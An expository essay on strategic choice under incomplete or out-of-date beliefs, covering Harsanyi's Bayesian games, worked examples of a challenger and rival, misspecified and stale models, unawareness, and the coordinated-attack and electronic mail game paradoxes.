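# Strategic choice with incomplete or out-of-date models of what others know

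## Games in which players do not know what the others know

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as a company's choice of price or a general's decision whether to attack. The company and the general usually know only part of what they would like to know about the other side. The company cannot see its competitor's costs. The general does not know how many guns the enemy has or how much the enemy has found out about his own army. Strategic choice with incomplete information is the part of game theory that covers what to do when one's beliefs about the others may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

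Early game theory mostly left out games in which players do not know what the others know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III Part I*, called this a major deficiency, since people in economic, political and military life often lack full information about the game they are playing. John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, set out a method in that paper and its two sequels that is still the standard one. In 1994 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with John Nash and Reinhard Selten, the first to go to game theorists (Gul, *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, 1997).

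### What a game consists of

A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. Payoffs are numbers that are higher for outcomes the player prefers. A player who is unsure what will happen tries to get the highest average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability. In a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right without seeing her choice. Both get 1 if the choices are up and left, or down and right, and both get 0 otherwise.

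A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given the player's beliefs about what the others will do. If Ann is 70% sure that Bob will go left, her expected payoff is 0.7 from up and 0.3 from down, so up is her best response. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Up and left is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. Down and right is also an equilibrium, and the definition gives Ann and Bob no basis for expecting one over the other.

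If Bob instead gets 1 exactly when Ann gets 0, no pair of definite choices is stable, because whichever player gets 0 would do better by switching actions. The game still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. In it, Ann and Bob each play either of their two actions with probability one half. The probabilities must be one half because a player will randomise between two actions only if both are equally good for that player, so each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent.

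People do not often make decisions at random, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein wrote. Robert Aumann, another game theorist, proposed an interpretation of mixed strategies that doesn't require them to, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds more natural. Each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe how uncertain the other players are about it. Bob has already decided, and the probability of one half measures Ann's uncertainty about his choice.

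### Unseen moves and unknown players

A player has imperfect information if it has not seen some of the earlier moves in the game, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. In poker, for example, the players cannot see each other's hands, but they all know the rules and what each hand is worth. A player has incomplete information if it does not know the game itself: what the others want, can do, or know. Harsanyi warned in a footnote against confusing the two, and his method is to turn incomplete information into imperfect information.

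Harsanyi first simplified the problem by showing that three kinds of ignorance can all be treated as ignorance about payoffs. Players may not know what their actions will physically bring about, what a player wants, or which strategies a player has available. For example, an army may not know whether its enemy has enough guns for a certain attack. It can treat the attack as available either way, but assign it a payoff so low for an enemy without enough guns that such an enemy would never choose it.

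Uncertainty about what another player knows fits the same scheme. A player can make their action depend on whether an event happened only if they have learned whether it did. So if I am unsure whether you have learned this, I am unsure which strategies are available to you.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about a plain fact, such as another player's payoffs or strength. For example, a shopper at a flea market has a first-order belief if she thinks the seller would accept twenty pounds for a lamp.

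A higher-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief. For example, a woman who has found out about her surprise party might act astonished when she opens the door because she believes that her friends believe that she does not know about it.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* opens with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. The guest glares at him, and he apologizes and says it was his fault. She already knew that, but once he has said it to her face, she knows that he knows it, he knows that she knows this, and neither can pretend otherwise. Whether people can act together sometimes depends on whether a fact is common knowledge or merely known to each of them, as a well-known puzzle about unreliable messages, the electronic mail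 game, illustrates.

Harsanyi thought the basic reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress was a regress of beliefs about beliefs. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. What the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, since that will affect the second firm's price, and then on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's beliefs, with no obvious place to stop. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. With five players, each has first-order beliefs about four others, and each of those four has beliefs about four players, so each player has sixteen second-order beliefs.

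### Harsanyi's construction

His way out was to replace the original game with another that has a lottery at the beginning. For the two firms it goes like this:

1. Before the firms choose anything, nature (a fictitious player that stands for chance) draws a type for each of them. A firm's type covers everything private about it that matters to the game: its costs, its financial resources and how much it has learned about the other firm.
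2. Both firms know the probabilities with which nature draws each *pair* of types.
3. Each firm sees its own type and does not see the other's.
4. Each firm uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the other's possible types are, given its own. The probability that the other firm has type *t*, given that mine is *s*, is the probability that nature draws *s* and *t* together, divided by the total probability that nature draws *s* for me.
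5. The firms choose their prices.

The first firm still does not know the second firm's costs, but those costs are now treated as the outcome of a chance move, like an opponent's hidden cards in poker. Both firms know the rules of this game, so the ordinary methods of game theory apply.

A player's type includes their beliefs about other players' beliefs. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes a type as a player's "tastes and thoughts". My type determines how likely I think each of your types is. Each of your types has its own beliefs about my types, so my type also determines what I believe about your beliefs, and so on through every higher level. Later theorists proved that, under mild technical conditions, every internally coherent hierarchy of beliefs has a corresponding type, so using types leaves none out.

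The lottery need not have actually happened. Battigalli calls it a metaphor, and Harsanyi admitted that it is unrealistic to imagine a firm that exists for a while before it learns its own costs. He also gave an alternative, which Selten had suggested to him, in which every possible type is a separate player who picks a strategy in advance, and the lottery then decides which of these players take part.

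The solution of such a game is a Bayesian equilibrium. A strategy is now a rule that tells a player what to do for each type it might have. A set of these rules is a Bayesian equilibrium if every type of every player gets the highest expected payoff it can, given its beliefs about the others' types and given the others' rules. In symbols, player *i* with type *tᵢ* picks the action *a* that maximises

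Σ *p*(*t₋ᵢ* | *tᵢ*) · *uᵢ*(*a*, *σ₋ᵢ*(*t₋ᵢ*); *tᵢ*, *t₋ᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the possible types *t₋ᵢ* of the other players, *p* is the probability from step 4, *σ₋ᵢ* stands for the others' rules and *uᵢ* is the payoff. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), proved that these are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the game with the lottery.

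An example from Battigalli shows how to find such an equilibrium. One player, Row, knows which of two states the world is in. The other, Column, does not, and assigns State 1 probability *p*. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, Row plays up | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| State 1, Row plays down | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Row plays up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 2, Row plays down | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

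In State 1, up is better for Row whatever Column does. Column can work this out, and so expects a payoff of *p* from playing right. Left gives Column a payoff of 1 in State 2 and 0 in State 1, so its expected payoff is 1 − *p*. Column therefore plays left if *p* is below one half and right if it is above. In State 2, Row does best to play up against left and down against right. So even though Row knows all the payoffs, Row cannot decide what to do in State 2 without knowing what Column believes.

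### The common prior

Step 2 of the construction relies on a strong assumption, the common prior, under which players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Two analysts who have read the same reports on a company and have no other information must then give it the same chance of going bankrupt, though real analysts often give different ones.

A Bayesian game does not require the players to share a common prior, and Battigalli defines one with a separate prior for each player. Harsanyi allowed for both cases and called games with a common prior "consistent". In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he argued for using a consistent model unless there is some special reason not to.

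A good argument for assuming a common prior is that equilibrium rules out very little if beliefs can be anything at all. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others under which they, too, choose rationalizable actions. Battigalli states a theorem that for any finite game with unknown payoffs, one can find types and priors, possibly different for each player, such that a single Bayesian equilibrium contains every rationalizable action. So without some restriction on beliefs, equilibrium rules out only the actions that mutual rationality already rules out. This makes the common prior useful but doesn't show that it is true. Two states that have spied on each other for decades might come close to satisfying it, but I see no strong reason to expect it of strangers who have just met.

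### A challenger and a rival

In an example with invented numbers, a challenger must decide whether to take on a rival. It gains 4 if the rival is weak, loses 6 if the rival is strong, and gets 0 if it holds off. If *q* is the probability that the rival is weak, a challenge is worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) on average, or 10*q* − 6. This is positive only if *q* is above 0.6, so the challenger should challenge if *q* is higher than that and hold off if it is lower.

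Suppose that the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that the challenger has an informant whose reports on the rival's strength are right four times out of five. By Bayes' rule, a report of weakness raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, and a report of strength lowers it to 0.2. The challenger therefore has two possible types, one for each report. It should challenge after a report of weakness, provided the rival has not grown stronger since. This earns it 2 on average.

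The rival has had no decision to make so far, but suppose a weak rival can now prepare in secret, at a cost of 2. Preparation makes it as hard to beat as a strong rival, so a challenger who faces it loses 6. A weak rival that has not prepared loses 5 if challenged. Preparing is therefore worth the cost only if the rival puts the chance of a challenge above 0.4, and that estimate depends on what it thinks the challenger believes.

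If the informant's existence is common knowledge, no fixed plan is stable. If the challenger always attacked after a report of weakness, a weak rival would always prepare. The challenger would then hold off, and the preparation would be wasted. The Bayesian equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. A weak rival prepares one time in four, which lowers the chance that a rival reported as weak is both weak and unprepared from 0.8 to 0.6, the point at which the challenger is indifferent between attacking and holding off. After a report of weakness, the challenger attacks half the time. Because a weak rival is reported as weak with probability 0.8, it faces a challenge with probability 0.4, which makes it indifferent between preparing and not preparing. On average, the challenger now gets 0 and a weak rival loses 2.

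The outcome changes if the rival does not know that the informant exists and the challenger knows this. The rival assumes that the challenger still puts the chance of weakness at 0.5 and will not attack, so it does not prepare. The challenger attacks whenever the informant reports weakness, and each of these attacks earns it 2 on average instead of 0. A weak rival now loses 4 on average instead of 2. Only the rival's belief about the challenger's beliefs has changed, since the rival is as strong as before and the challenger knows no more about its strength. The challenger therefore has good reason to keep its informant secret.

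## Incomplete, mistaken and out-of-date models of another agent

The challenger in the last example did not know whether its rival was weak, but it knew the possibilities and how likely each was. Many agents know less. An agent's model of another agent represents the other's type and way of choosing, and it can be incomplete, mistaken or out of date. The table separates five conditions, using a challenger whose rival is actually strong.

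| Condition | The challenger's model |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty that includes the true case | The rival may be weak or strong, and each has some probability. |
| Misspecification | The rival might in principle be strong, but the probability of this is zero. |
| Unawareness | The rival is weak. Its strength comes from a weapon that the challenger has never thought of. |
| Staleness of known age | The rival was weak six months ago and may have changed since. |
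| Unnoticed staleness | The rival is weak. The challenger saw this six months ago and treats it as today's news. |

These conditions can overlap. A challenger that treats an old sighting as certain and current assigns zero probability to its rival having armed since, so its model is misspecified as well as stale. The conditions are still worth separating because different evidence would reveal each one.

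### Uncertainty that includes the true case

Ordinary observation is enough here, because Bayes' rule moves probability towards the types that were more likely to do what the other agent has just done. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who use Bayes' rule in an infinitely repeated game can end up close to an equilibrium. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the result, this happens if the players can see each other's actions and each of them initially gave some positive probability, known as a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others really use.

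The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy because the other players are learning too. A player's list of possible strategies has to include those of players who are working from lists of their own. Several impossibility theorems show that no list can have this property together with certain other desirable ones.

Even players with a grain of truth typically do not learn to predict what the others would do in situations that never arise. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls this unavoidable for players who do not know their environment. For example, a challenger that never attacks may never find out how its rival would respond to an attack.

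### Misspecification

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each possibility, so any possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. If the true possibility is one of these, probability concentrates on whichever wrong one best fits the evidence.

For example, suppose a challenger sends 100 patrols to the border and counts how many the rival drives off. The challenger considers only two kinds of rival, one that drives off 20% of patrols and one that drives off 50%. The real rival drives off 80%. After losing 80 patrols, the challenger will be almost certain that it faces the 50% rival, because the 20% rival would have been far less likely to drive off that many. But a 50% rival would drive off 80 or more of 100 patrols less than once in a billion times. The challenger can use Bayes' rule to find out which of its models is better, but the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*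 (2017) points out that the rule generally cannot show whether either is correct.

To find that out, an agent has to compare its favoured model with what happened. If the other agent does something to which the model gave zero probability, the model is wrong. If the model gave every observed action some probability, the agent cannot reject it outright, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains, and has to judge whether the record as a whole is too unlikely under the model.

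Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a statistical test for this. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent uses its model to draw an action at random that the other might have taken. This builds up an imaginary record alongside the real one.
2. It scores both records on how well they fit the model's predictions.
3. It draws many more imaginary records, usually 50 in the experiments, to find out how much the scores vary by chance when the model is right.
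4. It rejects the model if the real record's score would be very unusual by that standard. The experiments used a significance level of 1%.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on simulated agents that chose at random, with probabilities that changed at every step and did not depend on other agents' actions. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct model and half with a wrong one. With most ways of scoring, the test was nearly always right. One score did badly when used alone because it measured only how often each action occurred overall, and in the long run all of these agents use every action about equally often.

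The test did worse with agents that adapted to their opponents. It generally accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. Some of these agents were decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the opponent has done. If a model was wrong only about branches that the opponent's play never reached, the record contained no evidence of the error. When the researchers made the opponent act at random, so that it reached more branches, the test rejected many more wrong models, especially of decision trees. It still did fairly badly with agents run by neural networks, some of which were almost identical.

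So an agent may have to do something unusual to find out that its model is wrong, which is one reason wrong models can persist through a lot of experience. The challenger, for example, might have to provoke a rival that it would be better off leaving alone.

### Unawareness

A challenger with a misspecified model can describe the possibility it has ruled out, whereas an unaware challenger has never conceived of that possibility. This difference can change what an agent does.

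Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, describe a decision maker who must choose between two policies. Policy 0 is right in state 0 and policy 1 is right in state 1. An expert who knows the state recommends one of them. Both lose 1 if the decision maker picks the wrong policy, and the expert loses another 10 for a false recommendation, so the expert does better by being honest.

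Suppose the expert recommends policy 1 to a decision maker who has thought of state 1 but gave it probability zero. Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an event that was given probability zero, so the decision maker has to form a new belief. Only state 1 would make the recommendation rational, so the decision maker switches to policy 1. A decision maker who has never conceived of state 1 can find no state in which the recommendation makes sense, and so concludes that the expert is irrational and sticks with policy 0. Even if this decision maker suspects they have missed something, they have no particular reason to think of state 1 rather than some other explanation.

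A player who is unaware of an option also cannot learn anything from another player's silence about it. In another of their examples, two people want to go to a concert together. The first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. The second would rather hear Mozart than either, whatever the first does, but the Mozart concert is in a distant town and he would need the first player's car. If she keeps the car, he can work out what she is planning. She could have had a payoff of 2 by lending it and joining him at the Mozart concert, so she must be hoping for more, and she can only get more if they both go to Bach. He therefore goes to Bach. Suppose instead that the Mozart concert is in their own town, he has not heard of it, and she does not mention it. He can't infer anything from her silence, because he does not know that there was anything to mention.

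This affects whether people disclose what they know. If buyers know that a seller could show them a test certificate, they will suspect poor results if the seller does not show it, so even sellers with mediocre results have reason to show theirs. In a second paper, *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper found that this pressure leads to full disclosure when everyone is aware of everything relevant, but may not when some people are unaware of something relevant.

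A player can know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent this by adding a "virtual" move to the player's model of the game, which stands for anything the other side might do that the player cannot describe. The player estimates the payoffs that would follow this move, much as a chess program looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon might therefore be readier to make peace.

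A player can also be wrong about what another player is aware of. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) gives an example in which Alice has a third action that she believes is secret. Bob has found out about it, and he knows that Alice does not realise he has. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: a1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice: a2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
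| Alice: a3 (secret) | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice and Bob are both right about the actions and the payoffs, but Alice thinks that Bob doesn't know about a3 and sees a game with only the top two rows. In that game a1 and b2 is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both of them, so she expects Bob to play b2. She plans to surprise him with a3 and get 4. Bob can work all this out and plays b3, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. Both would have done better if everyone had known that Bob knew about a3, because the only equilibrium would then have been a2 and b1, with 2 for each player.

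Such mistakes can also help the players. Feinberg's second example is a prisoner's dilemma played ten times. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Standard theory predicts defection in every round. But if each player thinks the other has not noticed that defecting is possible, neither wants to reveal the option early by defecting. They cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth, so each ends up with 18 instead of 0.

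A player finds out most directly that she was unaware of an action when she sees another player take it. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) distinguishes this kind of discovery, which adds possibilities to a player's model of the game, from ordinary learning, which rules them out. In the paper's example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, and she knows of only two actions the agent might take. She delegates because either action would leave her better off than doing the job herself. The agent then takes a third action, which gives him a payoff of 10 and leaves her with nothing. The next time, she does the job herself. The first round could not have been an equilibrium, in the sense of a settled pattern of play, because it changed the model of the game on which she had based her choice.

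Schipper proves that, in any finite game of this kind, some process of rational play and discovery reaches a point where nobody discovers anything more. Even then, the players may not fully understand the game, because each may still be unaware of actions that the other has no reason to take.

### A sighting of known age

A stale model was accurate when the agent formed it, but the agent has not updated it for changes since. Communication network engineers have studied this problem under the name "age of information". If a report describes the state of things at time *u*, *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines its age at time *t* as *t* − *u*. Asking for reports as often as possible does not always make them fresher, because they may queue in the network and be old when they arrive.

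To judge how useful a report still is, an agent needs to know both how old it is and how quickly its subject tends to change. *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization* (Sun and Cyr, 2018) gives the example of a car at 70 miles per hour, which travels about 15 metres in half a second. A report of the car's position may be too old to steer by after half a second, while a reading of its engine temperature from a few minutes ago is still good.

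Suppose the challenger knows both. It once saw for certain that the rival was weak. In each period since, a weak rival has become strong with probability 0.1 and a strong one has become weak with probability 0.05, whatever anyone else does. If *q* is the probability that the rival is weak in one period, then in the next it is

0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*).

*Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Real-time Tracking* (2021) uses an update of the same form for a source that has sent no new report. Starting from *q* = 1 and repeating the step *k* times gives

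*q* = 1/3 + (2/3)(0.85)^*k*.

The probability falls towards one third and levels off there, because at that point weak rivals become strong as often as strong ones become weak. A challenge is still worth 10*q* − 6 on average.

| Periods since the sighting | Probability that the rival is weak | Average payoff from a challenge | Value of a fresh look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
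| 3 | 0.74 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −0.15 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.46 | −1.35 | 1.86 |
| Long run | 0.33 | −2.67 | 1.33 |

The challenger should act on the sighting up to period 5 and not from period 6.

The last column shows how much the challenger would gain, on average, from another perfectly accurate look just before it decides. After such a look it would challenge only a weak rival, which is worth 4*q* on average. Without one it gets 10*q* − 6 if a challenge is worthwhile and 0 if it is not. The difference peaks at 2.4 when *q* = 0.6, where the challenger is indifferent between challenging and holding off. A look soon after the sighting would probably just confirm that the challenger should challenge, and a look much later would probably confirm that it should hold off. Looks are worth most in between, when they are most likely to prevent a bad challenge or reveal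 a good opportunity.

In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state. Sun and Cyr prove that once such a process has settled into its long-run pattern, an observation of it never becomes more informative about the present as it ages. The proof assumes that the times of the observations do not depend on what the process is doing. If the challenger had an informant who was certain to report as soon as the rival armed, hearing nothing would be evidence that the rival was still weak, and the sighting would remain as informative as when it was new.

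Sometimes an agent's own actions have changed things since the last report it received. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots that receive observations late. If the delay is constant, a robot can work out how likely each present state is from the last state it observed and its actions since then. If the delay varies but has a known maximum, the robot can hold each observation until it is as old as the maximum delay, and then treat the delay as constant. In the experiments, this worked almost exactly as well as when the delay was actually constant at that maximum. When reports are delayed, members of a team and players in repeated games also have to consider what the others have heard.

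### Staleness that goes unnoticed

A challenger that assumes its sighting is still current expects to gain 4 from every attack, but if it attacks in period 10, it loses 1.35 on average.

An old report can still be correct. *Version Innovation Age and Age of Incorrect Version for Monitoring Markovian Sources* (2024) describes a separate measure, the age of incorrect information, which counts the time since the receiver's information became wrong and is zero while it is right. If the rival arms in period 3 and stays armed, then by period 10 the challenger's sighting is ten periods old and has been wrong for seven. If the rival never arms, the sighting is still ten periods old, but its age of incorrect information is zero.

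The challenger can work out the first number if it recorded the date, but to work out the second it must also know when the rival armed. The rival can work out the second number if it knows what the challenger last saw. *Age of Incorrect Information under Delay* (2022) describes a network in which the sender is in a similar position to the rival. The sender sees the source directly and gets a receipt for each report, so it knows what the receiver currently believes.

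For some purposes, an agent can overlook the age of a report without harm. If a source has two states, is equally likely to switch in either direction, and is no more likely to switch than to stay put, the last report is the best guess about its present state, however old that report is. But the challenger needs to know how likely its guess is to be right. The rival is still more likely to be weak than strong in period 8, although attacking stopped being worthwhile after period 5.

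The challenger could detect the problem from a date on the report or from a new observation that contradicted it. From the contradiction alone, the challenger could not tell whether the report had gone out of date or had been wrong from the start. An agent that has an undated report and never checks it may find out only when an attack fails.

### A rival that responds

So far the rival has become stronger or weaker by chance. Suppose instead that it chooses, and that events go like this:

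1. The challenger sees that the rival is weak, and the rival knows this.
2. The rival decides whether to arm, at a cost of 1. The challenger cannot see whether it does.
3. The challenger decides whether to attack. A rival that is attacked while weak loses 5, and one that is attacked while strong loses nothing.

As with the rival that could prepare in secret, no definite plan is stable, so both sides randomise in equilibrium.

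The rival is indifferent when the loss from arming equals the expected loss from staying weak. If *c* is the probability of an attack, then 1 = 5*c*, so the challenger attacks with probability 0.2. The challenger is indifferent when the rival is weak with probability 0.6, so the rival arms with probability 0.4. On average the challenger gets 0, the same as if it never attacked, so the old sighting is worth nothing to it.

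An attack one period after the sighting was worth 3 against the drifting rival. Against the responding rival, it is worth nothing on average once that rival has had a chance to arm, because the rival arms just often enough to bring the attack's expected value to zero. The probability that the rival is weak therefore depends on the challenger's own payoffs, and no longer on how long ago the challenger saw it or how often rivals change on average.

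A challenger can lose a lot by mistaking one kind of rival for the other. If it thinks that a responding rival is drifting, it will attack without hesitation in the first five periods. A rival that foresees this will arm, and the challenger will lose 6. A challenger that makes the opposite mistake, treating a drifting rival as a responding one, loses less. It will attack only one time in five in period 1, so it will get 0.6 on average instead of 3.

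A fresh look after the rival has decided whether to arm would be worth 2.4 if the rival did not expect it, because 60% of the time the challenger would find the rival weak and gain 4 by attacking. If the rival expected the look, it would know that staying weak meant a certain attack, so it would always arm and the look would be worth nothing.

These results rest on several assumptions. The rival has time to arm before the attack, arming always works, and arming lowers the rival's payoff by less than the 5 it would lose if attacked while weak. If arming lowered its payoff by more than 5, the rival would never arm, and the sighting would keep its full value of 4. Each side also knows the other's payoffs, the two sides play only once, and the challenger cannot commit to a plan in advance.

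The rival must also know what the challenger saw. If the challenger had kept the sighting secret, as with the informant earlier, a rival that expected no attack would not arm, and the sighting would again be worth 4, however old it was. Real opponents often both drift and respond. An army's equipment wears out whatever the enemy does, but its generals can order more if they expect an attack.

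## Why it matters whether knowledge is shared

The rival in the last example has a reason to arm only if it knows what the challenger saw. Harsanyi's types also include every higher level of belief. No army or company can check an endless list of beliefs, but in some games even beliefs many levels up make a great deal of difference to what anyone should do.

### Coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army wait on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack without believing that the other will too. Because of thick fog, the generals can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp.

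Suppose North, the general on the north hill, sends word that he will attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, South, the general on the south hill, knows the plan. But North does not know that she knows, so she can't be sure he will attack. She sends back a confirmation, but does not know whether it has arrived.

Sending more messages does not solve this. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof for two hikers with the same problem. In terms of the attack, suppose that some number of delivered messages made it safe to attack, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message does not know that it arrived. For all the sender knows, one fewer message got through, which by assumption is not enough. So the sender will not attack, which contradicts the assumption that this number made it safe.

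This is hard to accept. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals telling their queen that they weren't ready to attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turns a problem closely related to the generals' into a game with probabilities and payoffs. The players still fail to coordinate, even though they don't need certainty and only have to do what is best on average.

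The payoffs here are a slightly simplified set that Lederman also uses. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| | Enemy weak | Enemy strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1 each | −2 each |
| One attacks alone | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both hold | 0 each | 0 each |

The game goes like this:

1. North learns whether the enemy is strong or weak. South does not.
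2. If the enemy is weak, North's computer sends a message to South's. Whenever either computer receives a message, it automatically replies. Each message has the same probability *e* of getting lost.
3. The exchange stops when a message gets lost. Each general sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and then decides whether to attack.

If the enemy is weak and the other general attacks with probability *x*, attacking is worth *x* − 2(1 − *x*), or 3*x* − 2. A general therefore needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will attack.

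Suppose that *e* is 0.1. The argument against attacking starts with the generals who have sent nothing and works upwards:

- **North has sent no messages.** He knows that the enemy is strong, so he holds.
- **South has sent no messages.** Either the enemy is strong, which had probability 0.5, or the enemy is weak and North's first message got lost, which had probability 0.05. She therefore gives a probability of 10/11 to a strong enemy. Attacking would be worth −1.73 at best, so she holds.
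- **North has sent one message and had no reply.** Either his message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. He therefore gives a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, to his own message having got lost. In that case South has sent nothing and will hold. Even if she were certain to attack otherwise, attacking would be worth −0.58 to him, so he holds.
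- **South has sent one message and heard nothing more.** By the same calculation, she gives a probability of 0.53 to her reply having got lost. In that case North has sent only one message and will hold, so she holds too.

The same step applies to North after two messages, then to South after two, and so on for ever. For any loss rate, the probability that the sender's own message got lost is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*).

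When a general gets no reply, the probability that the general's own message was lost, rather than the reply, is always above one half, because a reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived. The generals therefore hold even with better equipment. If *e* is 0.01, the computers will send 100 messages on average before one gets lost, but the probability is still just above one half.

Holding is the only rationalizable choice in this game. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium, and each general would get 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, since no finite number of levels of knowledge about the weakness has the same effect as common knowledge. *Faulty Communication* found that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically than the computers' are, and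 that it can hold for larger groups that never all meet at once.

### What the argument assumes

The generals use Bayes' rule, but they don't have to apply it exactly. North will hold as long as he thinks the probability that his message got lost is above one third, and the true probability is above one half. He would hold even if he guessed that the two explanations for the silence were equally likely.

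The equal loss rates matter more. If North's messages got lost 3% of the time and South's 10%, silence after his first message would leave only a 24% chance that it had got lost. North could then attack whenever the enemy was weak, and South could attack whenever she heard from him. If the rates were really equal, North's mistake of having too much faith in his own messages could help the generals in the same way, provided that both of them knew this about him.

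The argument also requires the loss from attacking alone to be greater than (1 − *e*) times the gain from a joint attack. If the loss were 0.5 instead of 2, attacking after one unanswered message could be worth 0.21 to North.

A second assumption is that the generals can reason to any depth. After twenty messages each, they must work through about forty steps to see that they should hold. Rubinstein suspected that his result seems strange because people do not use mathematical induction when they reason.

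Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, worked out what happens if each player can take only a limited number of steps of reasoning. Players with a limit of zero do not reason, and in the main version of the model they always attack. Every other player has some belief about how many steps the other player takes, always fewer than their own, and chooses a best response. Economists use such "level-k" models to explain how people behave in experiments.

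If each player thinks that the other reasons exactly one step less, each extra step of reasoning slightly lengthens the exchange a player needs before attacking. A North who can take *k* steps attacks only if he has sent more than *k*/2 messages.

This changes if players give enough weight to others who reason many fewer steps than they do. Suppose South will hold only if North's last message got lost and she reasons just one step less than he does. If North gives the second condition a probability of *κ*, the chance that she holds is *κ*/(2 − *e*). He will attack if this chance is below one third, so *κ* must be below (2 − *e*)/3, or 0.63 when *e* is 0.1. Strzalecki proves that if such doubts keep appearing as players reason further, there is some number of messages after which everyone can attack, however deeply they reason. This remains true even if some players reason without limit, as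 long as they are less than a third of the population.

The proof shows only that the generals can coordinate. They won't if the shallowest players always hold, because then everyone else holds too. But the shallowest players don't have to be reckless for the generals to coordinate. They can hold until they have received a thousand messages and attack after that.

*Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) gives a different account of limited reasoning, in which people do not distinguish between others whose beliefs differ only at high levels. In one example, Ann and Bob make eye contact, and both believe that a certain good is valuable. Ann believes that Bob believes this, but she has no definite view about what Bob thinks she believes about the good. She can still have beliefs at every level about the eye contact, because she needs to recognise only one simple event.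 Whenever they make eye contact, both believe that they have, so "Bob believes that I believe that we have made eye contact" is true exactly when both believe they have made eye contact.

People with limited reasoning ability can have common belief in a public event, even if they could never reach it by working through each level of "I believe that you believe". In the two generals' problem, the generals struggle because each receives messages out of the other's sight. If they could meet for a minute, they would not have to work through any levels.

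The third assumption is that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, and Lederman rejects it. He calls a general rational if the general attacks only when he believes that the other will. If North is rational and attacks, he must believe that South will attack. If he also believes that she is rational, he must believe that she believes he will attack. If he believes that she believes he is rational, he must believe that she believes that he believes she will attack. With common belief in rationality, the chain of beliefs never ends, so the generals can attack only if they have common belief that they will, which messages cannot give them.

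Lederman instead considers generals who have never met. Each thinks the other might be a fanatic who attacks no matter what, or might suspect him of being one. The chain of reasoning then fails at some step, and two perfectly rational generals can attack after a few messages.

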